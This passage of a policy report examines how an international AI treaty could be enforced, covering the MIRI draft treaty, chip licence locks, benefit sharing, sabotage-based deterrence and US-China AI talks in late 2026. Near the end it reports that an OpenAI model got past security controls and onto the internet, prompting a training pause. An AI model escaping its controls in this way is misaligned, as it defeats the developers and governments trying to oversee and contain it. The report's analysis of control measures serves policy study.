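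### Enforcement under the MIRI draft

The draft treaty avoids one weakness of UN sanctions because it has no end date and its inspectors would not need a new mandate every year. The United States and China would also each run their own monitoring and receive everything the treaty's technical staff collected. Neither could use a veto to end the other's monitoring, the way Russia ended the UN panel on North Korea.

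Inspections of suspicious sites would be easier to block. They would need the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could prevent an inspection of its own data centres. Once the council agreed, the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the host would also have to approve the inspectors, and it could reject every candidate, as Russia and China did to keep the restored Iran panel empty. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

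An accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could require closer monitoring, demand that the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. National governments would still have to carry out the sanctions, and their customs officers and banks would face the same temptations they faced in the UN campaigns.

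A country could leave the draft treaty after 12 months' notice, during which it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. A country leaving to build better AI would be very unlikely to give up the chips it needed. The draft's commentary acknowledges that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions.

As a last resort, the draft allows cyberattacks, seizures of chips and military strikes to stop dangerous AI development, including in countries outside the treaty. It bases this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, so using it to justify bombing a data centre would greatly stretch the law. A power willing to strike would not have to wait for coalition members who had tired of enforcement, but the strike might start a war.

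### Automatic brakes and locks on chips

A treaty could also include measures that take effect without a vote. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not require the two countries to trust each other. Snapback was a brake of this kind, but it restored only the legal ban, not its enforcement.

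A restriction works better if it needs nobody's cooperation once it is in force. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger new model to help develop the next one. The wait would start automatically, and regulators would have to act only to extend it. Companies could still argue about whether a model was strong enough to trigger it. OpenAI has suggested measuring models by how well they predict text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate this in different ways.

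Controls inside the chips would go further. Scher and colleagues describe locks that would stop a chip from working unless several countries kept renewing its licence. UN monitoring ends when governments fail to renew it, but failing to renew these licences would stop the AI instead. A country that left the treaty would lose most of its computing power, and that loss would matter more as AI became more valuable. A large enough penalty could delay defection for several years, as in the last row of the table.

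Older chips have no such locks, and a country that makes its own chips could leave the locks out. Governments would also worry about what else the locks might do. Chinese officials are reportedly wary of tampering with H200s and would be unlikely to welcome chips that Washington could switch off. Any government with a say over licence renewals could also hold them up to win concessions, as Hungary did with the EU's sanctions. The MIRI draft mentions the locks, along with switches that would let China and the United States permanently disable each other's clusters, but requires neither.

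### Sharing the benefits, or threatening sabotage

Donors compensated some of Iraq's neighbours for about a year in 1990 and 1991, then stopped. Sharing the benefits of AI could last longer. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis describe three forms of this, in which countries share resources for AI, access to it or the profits from it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, suggests that benefit sharing could attract countries that are not leading AI developers. It also describes a plan under which certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

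In the basic case of the game, the compensation a government needs rises from 7 in year 2 to 23 in year 3 and 55 in year 4. A fixed grant would soon be too small, but a share of profits would grow if AI became more valuable. Access has the further advantage that the suppliers can withdraw it as a penalty if a country stops enforcing.

Benefit sharing would be most useful for countries like Jordan in the 1990s, which lose by enforcing and have little say over the agreement. It would do much less to keep the United States or China in a treaty, because they would supply most of the benefits. Poorer countries may also be able to get AI from another source. Xi has proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS countries, a group that includes China, India and Brazil. If those were good enough, the threat of losing American AI would be less effective.

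In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence that needs no coalition, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). If a country tried to build AI that would let it dominate or endanger the others, its rivals could sabotage the project, for example with a cyberattack. Each country would expect this and hold back. The paper says it is describing a situation that may soon exist between the great powers, not advocating attacks.

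An attacker would lose little trade by sabotaging AI projects and would not depend on dozens of customs services, so fatigue should be a smaller problem than it is with sanctions. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence would probably slow AI down without permanently halting it. It also warns that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile attack, which would make the situation dangerously unstable.

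That may already be starting to happen. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to prevent theft, and says it has fixed more than 18,000 security weaknesses. These measures would also make sabotage harder. Force can also make monitoring harder, as it did in Iran, where inspectors have been unable to verify the enriched uranium since the June 2025 bombing.

### What governments and laboratories wanted in late 2026

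In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which match closely except that the American one uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

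Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi, meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. China's state news agency reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). None of these agreements limits how capable an AI system may be or sets consequences for a country that breaks it. The incident channel could still be useful, since governments that hear of accidents quickly are less likely to fall two years behind the danger.

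The same day, Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States would "oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI. His government had just tightened its controls on chips in foreign data centres. But according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, American media reported that he had put off tougher limits before the summit, and he told reporters that it was unwise to insult China just before a visit. If a president will postpone controls that favour the United States to keep a meeting friendly, he would probably also postpone treaty limits that bound American companies too.

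The leading laboratories were asking for more regulation than either government was offering. In June, Amodei had argued for binding rules modeled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. On 30 November he proposed a federal law that would require outside audits, let regulators block dangerous models and limit how fast AI could improve itself. Anthropic also imposed a 14-day wait on itself between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research aimed at making later models more capable. The company is delaying its next large training run but is still doing smaller experiments.

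A few hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards work before moving to each higher level. OpenAI had already paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after one of them got past security controls and onto the internet. The company says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and wants common standards so that careful developers do not fall behind, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. OpenAI has not explained what role governments should have or what should happen to companies that break the rules.

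AI companies face a free-rider problem that they may not be able to solve themselves. Rivals that agreed to slow down could be breaking competition law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. A law would remove that obstacle in the United States but would not bind Chinese developers.

Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, so both governments have a reason to avoid a quarrel over AI before then. Anthropic plans to start its delayed training run the same month, but Amodei has said he will extend the delay if the company's security has not improved enough.
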